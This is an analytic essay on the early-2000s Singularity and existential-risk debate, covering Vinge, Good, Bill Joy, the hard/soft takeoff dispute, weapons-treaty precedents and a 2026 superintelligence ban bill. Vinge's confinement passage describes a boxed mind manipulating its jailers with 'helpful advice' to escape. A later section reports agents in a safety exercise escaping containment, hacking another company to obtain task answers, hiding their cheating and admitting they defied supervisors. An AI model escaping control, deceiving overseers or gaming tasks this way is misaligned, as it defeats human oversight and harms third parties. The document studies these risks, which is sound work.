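# The Singularity as an existential risk in the early 2000s: the arguments for and against regulation

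## What the Singularity meant, and why Vinge thought it dangerous and unstoppable

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress, and after which people can no longer predict events. In this scenario, people build or become minds cleverer than any now alive, and those minds build cleverer ones still. Between about 2000 and 2008, a small circle of technologists and philosophers argued that this might happen within their lifetimes. They also thought it might go badly enough to count as an existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. They disagreed about whether law could help. The debate grew out of a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician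 and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction.

### Good's machine and Vinge's essay

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than its makers could. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and many of the later disputes were about those two questions.

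Good was hopeful about the outcome. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. It was not, and Vinge thought that such a machine would not be docile.

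*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Vinge wrote the essay for a symposium in March 1993, where he and the roboticist Hans Moravec were among the keynote speakers (NASA, 1993). On his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the idea in print.

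Vinge described the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word comes from mathematics and physics. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that in those fields it marks a place where some regularity breaks down or the rules change, and that nothing need become infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, but von Neumann seems to have meant the ordinary acceleration of technology. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

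In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from thirteen writers, himself included, and several of them attacked the claim that events after a Singularity would be unpredictable. Bostrom distinguished knowing little about the world after a Singularity from the stronger claim that nobody could know anything about it. The stronger claim would leave no reason to try to steer events, since nobody could foresee what any present action would lead to, so any argument about law has to assume the weaker one. Bostrom thought that the values of whoever built the first superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field) would tell an observer a good deal about what followed. Vinge answered that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but that a more level-headed view had come to look more plausible to him over the years. He defended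 the milder claim that a superhuman world would be different in kind from any past one, and harder to know.

Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity. People might become so closely linked with computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent themselves. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Based on the hardware trend, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

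Nobody knew how much further hardware had to improve to match the brain, which weakened the argument from the trend. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would reach the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, so that computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge conceded, there might never be a Singularity, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

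In his 2005 talk, Vinge added that the Singularity could also fail to happen if the best achievable software improved only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what programs can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear improvement in software. Two years later he devoted a whole lecture, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), to such possibilities, though he still thought it plausible that in the fairly near future people could create, or become, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

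### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge thought the result could be "pretty bad". He considered physical extinction one possibility, and perhaps not the worst. He asked readers to think of how people treat animals, and imagined minds of human ability serving as parts of larger ones, some used only for signal processing. Earlier in the essay, he had argued that people could not avoid the danger by confining such a machine, building rules into it, or forbidding it.

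The argument about captivity was a reply to Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology (engineering matter atom by atom). Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened humanity's position, but he held that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a narrow data link to the outside, held by jailers who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within some years of your time, you would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, one day for the jailers would be about 2,700 years for you, and a jailer who took a minute to reply would give you almost two years to plan your next message.

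Vinge's picture still relies on two assumptions. By casting the reader as the prisoner, he assumed without argument that the machine would want to escape. Bostrom, in Hanson's collection, denied that enough intelligence alone makes a mind rebellious; that would be at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. This does not make confinement safe, because it might still obstruct some quite different aim of the machine's. Vinge also assumed that, given enough time to think, the machine would work out how to escape. The philosopher Max More, another of Hanson's contributors, replied that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The jailers could also run the machine at human speed, or accept only answers that they can check for themselves, and either measure would take away much of its advantage.

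Vinge partly answered that last point. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and contrasted it with a "strongly superhuman" mind that is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind run at enormous speed might live a thousand years as a dog without one human insight. Jailers could not remove a difference in kind by slowing the machine down. But Vinge's thought experiment about confinement concerns only speed, so it is not evidence about strongly superhuman minds. It shows that a narrow channel is a poor safeguard if the people at the other end act on advice they do not understand, which is not enough to support his verdict that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

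Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, modelled on the laws Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so commercial and military competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

That argument holds only if safety makes a machine less capable, which may not always be true. Buyers don't want a machine that ignores their wishes, so the market favors some kinds of safety. Buyers must also be free to choose an unbound machine and able to escape most of the harm it does. A legislature could change either condition, by banning unbound machines or by making their owners liable. Vinge's case against rules therefore depends on his case against prohibition, because if a state could keep unbound machines off the market, bound ones would not have to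 compete with them.

A technical reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, who agreed that designers should assume nobody can restrain a superintelligence by force. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) hoped to design what he called Friendly AI rather than write a long list of prohibitions. Such an AI's goals would stay benevolent towards people as it improved itself, because it would want to learn what benevolence requires and to keep its goals that way. The design existed only on paper in 2001, but if someone could build it, the trade-off that Vinge relied on might disappear.

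Vinge discussed prohibition the most briefly of the three, but that part of his essay matters most for regulation. He wrote that even if every government understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it, progress would continue, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids an advance gives up that advantage to someone else, so a ban would change who reaches the Singularity first without preventing it.

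This argument is strong against a law in one country. It holds against a treaty that every capable state had joined only if someone could cheat without being noticed, and Vinge did not discuss detection. His premise about fearful governments has an odder problem. A government that believed the rest of his essay would expect no one to control the machine, so it is unclear why it would race to build one.

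The best defense of Vinge's argument rests on the word "every". Advances come one at a time, each brings some advantage, and nobody can tell beforehand which one goes too far. Vinge expected the last step to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only tweaking some parameters. That is a serious problem for anyone deciding where a ban should draw the line, but it doesn't prove that no ban could hold.

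Vinge gave little evidence that the Singularity could not be stopped. He examined no real treaty, and his only example of a law against thinking machines was the fictional ban in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), the slightly different version published in *Whole Earth Review*, omits even that example. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish contributor to Hanson's collection, offered a closer test case while making a different point. He wrote that the United States could not enforce worldwide control over the development of nuclear weapons, but that the nuclear powers did eventually manage to discourage their spread. This mixed record does not support Vinge's certainty or much confidence in a ban.

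In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge described what an unchecked race might look like. Two states with military programmes, each convinced that the first superintelligence means final victory, spy on each other and take greater and greater risks as the race enters its last hours. He wrote that this might be a real extinction event. The scenario is at least as good a reason for states to seek an agreement as it is to think they cannot reach one. Vinge did not change his mind about bans, and in 2005 he still found the arguments that they were futile "very good".

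These arguments all concern bans. Vinge wrote nothing about licences, inspections or conditions on research. He proposed nudging events, observing that even the largest avalanche starts from small things, so people might still choose better starting conditions. He favoured pursuing "intelligence amplification", work on networks and interfaces that make people more capable, alongside research on AI. He had hoped to find it clearly safer than AI but admitted that he had not. It could create a sinister elite, and humans have instincts from millions of years of deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

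### Hard and soft takeoff

Whether anyone could act in time depends on how long the transition takes. In a soft takeoff, the rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence takes years or decades, which leaves time for the public to react and for governments to pass laws. In a hard takeoff, it happens too fast for institutions to respond. Vinge thought a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, perhaps without obvious precursors, and Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary gave days or hours. These figures are more illustrations than measurements, and Yudkowsky allowed for weeks elsewhere in the same work.

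Vinge expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can test things in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such tests at much higher speeds would outpace people by as much as people outpace animals. He did not welcome this conclusion. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff, but thought a hard one would be more like an earthquake than a social change and might be beyond any rational planning. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that humanity's actions matter to the outcome, especially if the transition takes years.

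The usual mechanism for a hard takeoff was a seed AI, an AI built to improve its own design so that each version builds a better one. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined the term, which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Yudkowsky (2000) assumed in *The Plan to Singularity* that smarter-than-human intelligence would come from such a program.

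By 2001 Yudkowsky was treating an extremely rapid takeoff as the case to plan for, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first was an engineer's rule that what counts as a cautious estimate depends on its purpose. A cautious revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted a design for a benevolent AI to work even in the most extreme case. The second reason was that he thought a rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome anyway. The rule is sensible for a designer even if a rapid takeoff is improbable, but it can mislead when choosing a policy, because a law that would do much good in a slow transition looks worthless to anyone who plans only for a fast one.

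Hanson's own 1998 comment is the most useful objection in his collection to the idea of a fast Singularity. He described an engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter, over and over. If the job stays equally hard while the engineer gets quicker, each round takes a little less time than the one before. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds would take only 101 months in total. But if each further 1 per cent is also 1 per cent harder to find, every round takes a month, and after 101 months the engineer is only about 2.7 times as capable as at the start. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows.

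Hanson thought the evidence suggested that further improvements in intelligence would get harder. He pointed out that students learn the most valuable ideas first, and that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up the improvement of chips, because the design work got harder as the engineers got better. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would still need money, cooperation and physical equipment, and most of the world would go on at its old pace.

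None of these examples involves a mind that rewrites itself, so Yudkowsky could answer that they do not apply. In his later post *hard takeoff*, he argued that a soft takeoff was unlikely because it would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He also argued that nobody could make quantitative predictions about the process. A reader objected in the comments that without such predictions, nobody could know that the right law was unlikely, which seems correct. Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute later filled a book. In the early 2000s, there was too little evidence for either a hard or a soft takeoff to settle what regulation should be.

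### The debate around 2000

AI at the time offered little support for the idea of a Singularity. Its most famous success, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Yudkowsky said it did so essentially through brute force. The nearest thing to a seed AI was Eurisko, an older program by Douglas Lenat built from rules of thumb, some of which could alter the others. In practice, it altered pieces of program code and discarded the ones that crashed. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but acknowledged that it had no general intelligence.

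Computers were getting faster, and in November 2000 the leading supercomputer, IBM's ASCI White, performed about 4.9 trillion arithmetic operations a second on the standard test. Processor clocks had reached a gigahertz, or a billion ticks a second, while a neuron might fire 200 times a second. That ratio of five million to one makes Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner somewhat more plausible, although a clock tick is not comparable to a thought.

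The people who argued about the Singularity formed a small, closely connected group. Drexler, who chaired the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, endorsed Yudkowsky's 2001 book. Its publisher was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI designer Ben Goertzel also endorsed the book, and in February 2002 he and Yudkowsky were debating on the SL4 mailing list which kinds of self-modification a seed AI would need (Yudkowsky 2002). The inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, reprinted Vinge's essay as *What is the Singularity?*. Wider attention came slowly. *The New York Times* profiled Vinge in August 2001, and a user called mindpixel shared the article on the technology site Slashdot in a post titled *Vinge and the Singularity*.

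There were three policy options. The first was to prohibit the dangerous research, as Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, urged in 2000. Supporters of a ban had to explain how they would stop a country or laboratory that refused to join. The second was to regulate AI development by permitting it under conditions enforced by inspections or penalties. Vinge's argument is weaker against regulation, because regulation doesn't require anyone to give up the whole advantage of AI. But regulators need time to act and something that inspectors can find, and they would have neither if a seed AI improved itself to superintelligence within days on ordinary computers.

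The remaining choice was to leave developers alone. Some supporters thought laws would make a dangerous transition more dangerous, while others, at least in the 1990s, saw no danger that justified a law. Yudkowsky took the second view in his contribution to Hanson's collection. He declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, and that the Singularity was good and certain to come unless humanity destroyed itself first. Vinge replied that this view appealed to him too, and that he distrusted it for that reason. Many of the most successful ideologies, he said, had presented an outcome as both good and inevitable, whether or not their claims were true.

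## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the sceptics who answered him

Bill Joy, an engineer who had worked on computers and networks for about 25 years, made the best-known case for prohibition. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* cover story in April 2000, he asked people to stop developing certain technologies and to limit the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He called this relinquishment. His critics could not easily call him an enemy of computers, because he had written much of Berkeley Unix, an early operating system, and had co-chaired the US president's advisory committee on information technology. By October, he was writing or speaking about the danger at least once a week, according to *Our Technological Future* (Dixon, 2000).

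Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most describes people handing more and more decisions to machines because machines make them better, until nobody can run the system unaided and switching it off would amount to suicide. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written that passage. His bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but still thought his reasoning needed an answer.

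Joy found another route to the same outcome in Hans Moravec's book *Robot*. When the isthmus of Panama connected the Americas, northern placental mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robot industries to displace people in the same way in a completely free market, by driving the price of matter, energy and space above what humans could afford. He thought governments might delay this for a long time by taxing the robots' output. Neither danger requires a machine that escapes or attacks anyone. Joy quoted both passages at length but based his own case on other grounds.

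### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy's case starts from the danger that an engineered organism, a microscopic machine or a robot, unlike a bomb, might make copies of itself. He grouped these technologies as GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including AI). He feared that someone would use genetic engineering to build a plague that kills selectively. On nanotechnology, he cited Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem.

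The copying argument fits biology best, because organisms already copy themselves, and it fits AI rather badly. Joy knew that programs can spread through a network, but he considered this a nuisance that at worst disables a machine or takes down a network service. His robots become dangerous by building more robots, which would take factories and raw materials, and people would presumably notice. In Good's and Vinge's arguments, the danger comes from a mind that outthinks people, however few copies of it exist. Joy wrote that an intelligent robot could make "evolved copies of itself", but he said little about each generation being cleverer than the last. A reader who shared Vinge's worry could accept everything Joy wrote about replication and still think he had missed the main problem.

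Joy thought individuals or small groups would be able to misuse GNR without large facilities, because they would need only knowledge, which can be copied freely. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes. Governments had developed all three, whereas GNR was mostly the work of companies chasing enormous profits.

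Past biological attacks by small groups and individuals only partly support that claim. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 but hurt nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. One skilled person could evidently do great harm, but this scientist had years of practice and access to government materials as well as knowledge.

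Joy based his timetable on computer hardware. He had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, until physicists told him about advances in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements. He then expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That would require power to double about every eighteen months for thirty years. Dixon estimated that processor speed had historically doubled every two years, a pace that would increase it only about 33,000-fold over the same period. Joy also expected nanotechnology's "assemblers", devices that build things molecule by molecule, within twenty years. No one had built a general-purpose assembler by 2020, and molecular electronics did not become the lucrative industry he predicted.

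Joy moved from computing power to intelligence in a single step, and this is the least supported part of his essay. He admitted that he had never felt, when designing software and microprocessors, that he was designing an intelligent machine, because the results were so fragile and so clearly unable to think. He concluded from this that engineers overestimate their abilities, and that a world remade by intelligent machines would probably not turn out as its designers hoped. Several of his critics also started from the fragility of software, but they concluded that intelligent machines were far off.

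Joy cited two estimates to show how bad the odds were. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil believed that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Neither man had calculated the risk from GNR. Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed many possible disasters and offered 30 per cent as a judgement about the next five centuries, a timeframe Joy didn't mention. Spread evenly, that risk is about 7 per cent a century.

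In a note, Joy added that Leslie's figure would be substantially higher for anyone who accepts the Doomsday Argument of the physicist Brandon Carter. The argument treats a person alive today as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the final total will be 200 billion if extinction comes soon or 20 trillion if it doesn't. A random person would have a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion in the first case, and a one in 200 chance in the second. Being this early is therefore a hundred times more likely if extinction comes soon, which raises a starting estimate of 30 per cent to about 98 per cent. Philosophers dispute whether anyone may treat themselves as a random draw. Even if they may, the argument only revises an existing estimate, as Joy acknowledged, so the result still depends on Leslie's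 judgement.

Kurzweil's remark has less support. It was useful to Joy because it allows any risk up to a half, but it is only a turn of phrase. Joy's own history of the atomic bomb contains a better example of how to estimate a risk. Before the first test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Nobody in 2000 could do a comparable calculation for an intelligent robot.

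Joy then considered two ways of living with the danger. People might spread into space, using probes that copy themselves from star to star, but that would abandon most of those now alive, and the danger might follow those who left. The other option was to build shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones. Joy answered that such a shield could attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system can attack its own body, and he claimed that defences against GNR would in general be at least as dangerous as the threats. He gave little support for this claim, and vaccines, which are also shields, have done far more good than harm.

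Having rejected both alternatives, Joy wrote that relinquishment was the only realistic one he could see. An argument by elimination works only if it considers every alternative, and he hardly considered regulation. He mentioned it in a note about strict liability, which makes developers pay for any harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. The nanotechnology writer David Forrest had pointed out that no company could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so liability could not create the right incentive. That left government regulation, which Joy dismissed as "not a comforting thought". He did not explain why a government could be trusted to suppress these technologies if it could not be trusted to regulate them.

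### How he proposed to enforce it

Joy wanted humanity to agree on what to give up, but he offered no draft law or list of forbidden experiments. Dixon, who was sympathetic, noticed at the time that the essay had little practical detail. It does outline an enforcement scheme, though, ranging from international treaties to the consciences of individual engineers.

The treaties were the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Joy called the earlier American decision to abandon biological weapons, alone and without preconditions, "a shining example of relinquishment". He thought verifying a similar relinquishment of GNR would be difficult but possible. Verification would require a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open their secrets to inspection,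 perhaps in return for new forms of intellectual property protection, and Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

Inspectors would also need help from scientists and engineers. Joy asked them to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction, and Joy wanted to extend that call to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

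Joy's account of the danger weakens the case for his remedy. He had argued that small groups could cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials. If that is right, inspectors have very little to look for, and one person who refuses the oath may be enough to cause such destruction.

Joy's best answer is that relinquishment would stop dangerous research before its results were published. An amateur who can follow published instructions usually could not have devised them, so a ban on the original research might need to apply to only a few well-equipped laboratories. This explains why Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge and not just its use. But someone would have to identify the dangerous result before anyone had found it, and Joy himself stressed that dangerous power builds up through small advances, each sensible on its own.

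### The weapons treaties as a precedent

The Biological Weapons Convention is a much weaker precedent than Joy suggested. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

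The Soviet Union signed the treaty and helped to administer it, but secretly expanded its weapons programme. It employed tens of thousands of people in the programme, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, published a memoir about it in 1999.

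All of this was public when Joy wrote. His source on biological weapons was a 1999 lecture by the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had led the team that traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the military plant. Joy's essay mentions none of it, though it bears directly on his proposal. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and the Soviet Union took the opportunity to get ahead, despite a treaty that both had signed. Vinge had predicted this outcome for any ban on a technology that brings a military advantage.

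Joy wanted to enlarge the verification regime for biological weapons, but no such regime existed. Negotiators had been trying since 1995 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and he may have had their draft in mind. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly because inspectors might expose the secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies. Joy had foreseen this conflict between commercial secrecy and inspection, and had hoped to settle it.

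The history of these treaties supports part of Joy's case. Most members of the biological convention appear to have kept their word, and Pasechnik's defection resembles the whistleblowing that Joy hoped for, though it came about fifteen years into the programme. The chemical convention is a better precedent. It took effect in 1997, with lists of controlled chemicals, thresholds above which members must declare them, and inspectors who visit ordinary industrial plants. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, but inspectors established that it had, which nobody had the power to do in Sverdlovsk. Those inspectors look for named substances in measurable amounts, and Joy did not identify any equivalent for AI.

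Joy conceded that both treaties also had an advantage that limits on GNR would lack. Nerve gas and weaponised anthrax have almost no buyers besides armies, so states gave up little by renouncing them. The most valuable products of AI research, however, might come from the same work as the most dangerous ones.

### The replies

On 1 April 2000, within weeks of the essay's appearance, its argument was discussed publicly at a Stanford University panel called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, convened it. Joy sat with Kurzweil and Moravec, whose forecasts he had relied on. The others were the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the astronomer Frank Drake, and John Holland and John Koza, who had pioneered ways of improving programs by a kind of artificial evolution. Joy had not explained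 how faster hardware would lead to intelligent software, a subject Holland and Koza knew well. Hofstadter invited no lawyer or diplomat, so the panel was better placed to discuss whether the machines would come than what a government could do about them. He was still undecided in 2007, when he told an interviewer that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mixed good ideas with crazy ones in a way that made them hard to separate. By 2023, he was saying publicly that AI frightened him.

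The most substantial reply came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when forecasters saw early plans for nuclear generators and predicted a miniature reactor in every home. Enthusiasts then predicted the end of power monopolies and the death of the city, while pessimists predicted apocalypse. Both camps had extrapolated from the technology alone and left out the people and institutions that decide what becomes of it.

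In the longer *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) called this "tunnel vision". They agreed with Joy that self-replication posed a profound challenge, but argued that a forecast that leaves out society makes the threat look enormous, the possible solutions trivial, and the road ahead unavoidable. Joy's own essay contains an example that supports their argument. He reported that US regulators had approved about 50 genetically engineered crops for unlimited release, but also that the public seemed to be rejecting unlabelled modified food. Customers were already slowing one of his three technologies, although nobody had relinquished any of them.

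This is a good objection to Joy's picture of a civilisation with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but it offers less reassurance. Shoppers can refuse a tomato because they can see it and have time to think about it, while a hard takeoff would leave no time for that. Social restraint also requires people to act. Joy's campaign was part of the response that Brown and Duguid expected from society, as is regulation, so their argument counts much more against relinquishment than against law.

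Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, disputed the forecast on different grounds. In *One Half a Manifesto*, he objected to a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", which turned computing into an ideology. He argued that hardware was improving exponentially but software was not, a point he developed in *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2000). Large programs were brittle, so a small error or unexpected input could crash them, and more computing power mostly let people write bigger and clumsier ones. The *Los Angeles Times* later recalled in *Jaron Lanier* that he thought a "Planet of Help Desks" more likely than a planet ruled by machines.

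Lanier applied the same idea to the plague Joy feared. He thought, roughly, that biological technology cheap enough to give everyone near-immortality would also be cheap enough to give everyone terrible weapons, but that bad software would keep both expensive. This prediction failed badly for one central tool of biology. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about 100 million dollars in 2001 to under 1,000 dollars by the early 2020s, in large part because of software. High cost would have been a poor safeguard anyway, since a state could pay it.

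Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, made two objections, which the Foresight Institute excerpted in *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. The first, which resembles Lanier's, is that chips do not get smarter just because they get faster. The second would hold even if they did. Dertouzos argued that people cannot judge the consequences of technologies even with hindsight. He pointed out that they still can't say whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to make such judgements in advance.

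Sid Karin, who ran a national supercomputing partnership, published a friendlier reply in July 2000. He disagreed with most of Joy's analysis and did not believe that technologists were inevitably creating monsters, but he thought Joy had started a discussion that every scientist and engineer had a duty to join. He wondered why Joy had picked only three technologies, when computing was already raising hard questions. Vets were putting identity chips in pets, and Karin expected that someone would soon suggest putting them in children. He also thought fear could do harm, and gave nuclear power as an example of a useful technology that fear might be keeping people from using. Karin did not argue that self-replicating machines were impossible or propose a policy for dealing with them, but he did argue that the decisions should not be left to politicians and professional ethicists.

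Others accepted more of the danger but objected to Joy's remedy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier thinking on the subject. Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead, and Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that relinquishment would itself be dangerous.

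### "It will not happen" and "it is too early"

The sceptics made two different claims. The first was that intelligent machines were not coming, or not within any period worth planning for. Lanier's argument about brittle software and Dertouzos's first objection are of this kind. The second was that nobody yet knew enough about what was coming to write rules for it. Dertouzos made this claim in his second objection, and Brown and Duguid came close to it when they trusted society to adjust along the way. A person could hold either claim without the other. For example, someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 might still have thought that a law written in 2000 would forbid the wrong things.

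The first claim has failed as a forecast about AI. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. Lanier was right that software is full of faults, but an AI that can find faults in other people's software can benefit from them. The incident also bears on Vinge's argument about confinement, because the agents escaped without being the strongly superhuman minds he was writing about.

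AI has also begun to speed up AI research, a possibility Joy barely discussed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). This is some way short of Good's intelligence explosion, and Hanson's question about whether each further improvement gets harder is still open. But Joy's date of 2030 for intelligent machines now looks far more reasonable than his critics allowed, though his nanotechnology forecasts look worse.

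In 2000, the stronger objection to regulation was that it was too early. A law written then to contain dangerous AI would have had to describe machines that nobody knew how to build. Joy pointed to self-copying robots and molecular electronics, and a statute based on his essay would probably have missed the large trained models that worry legislators now. But this objection can be made indefinitely. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, wrote in 1980 that people can't foresee a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and that by the time the effects are plain, it has become hard to change. As of 2026, the objection has lost most of its force for AI, because legislators can point to particular abilities and incidents. They now argue about what the rules should forbid and whether one country can act alone.

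### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The nearest current equivalent of relinquishment is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It followed an October 2025 public statement in which scientists and other public figures called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a parallel effort in Britain.

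The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026) explained in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

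A further provision bans developing, possessing or funding any system that shows even one of six "precursor" characteristics. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers by circumventing restrictions, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify its own functions, according to Reason and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Reason*, which opposes the bill, pointed out that the sponsors had described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories already have.

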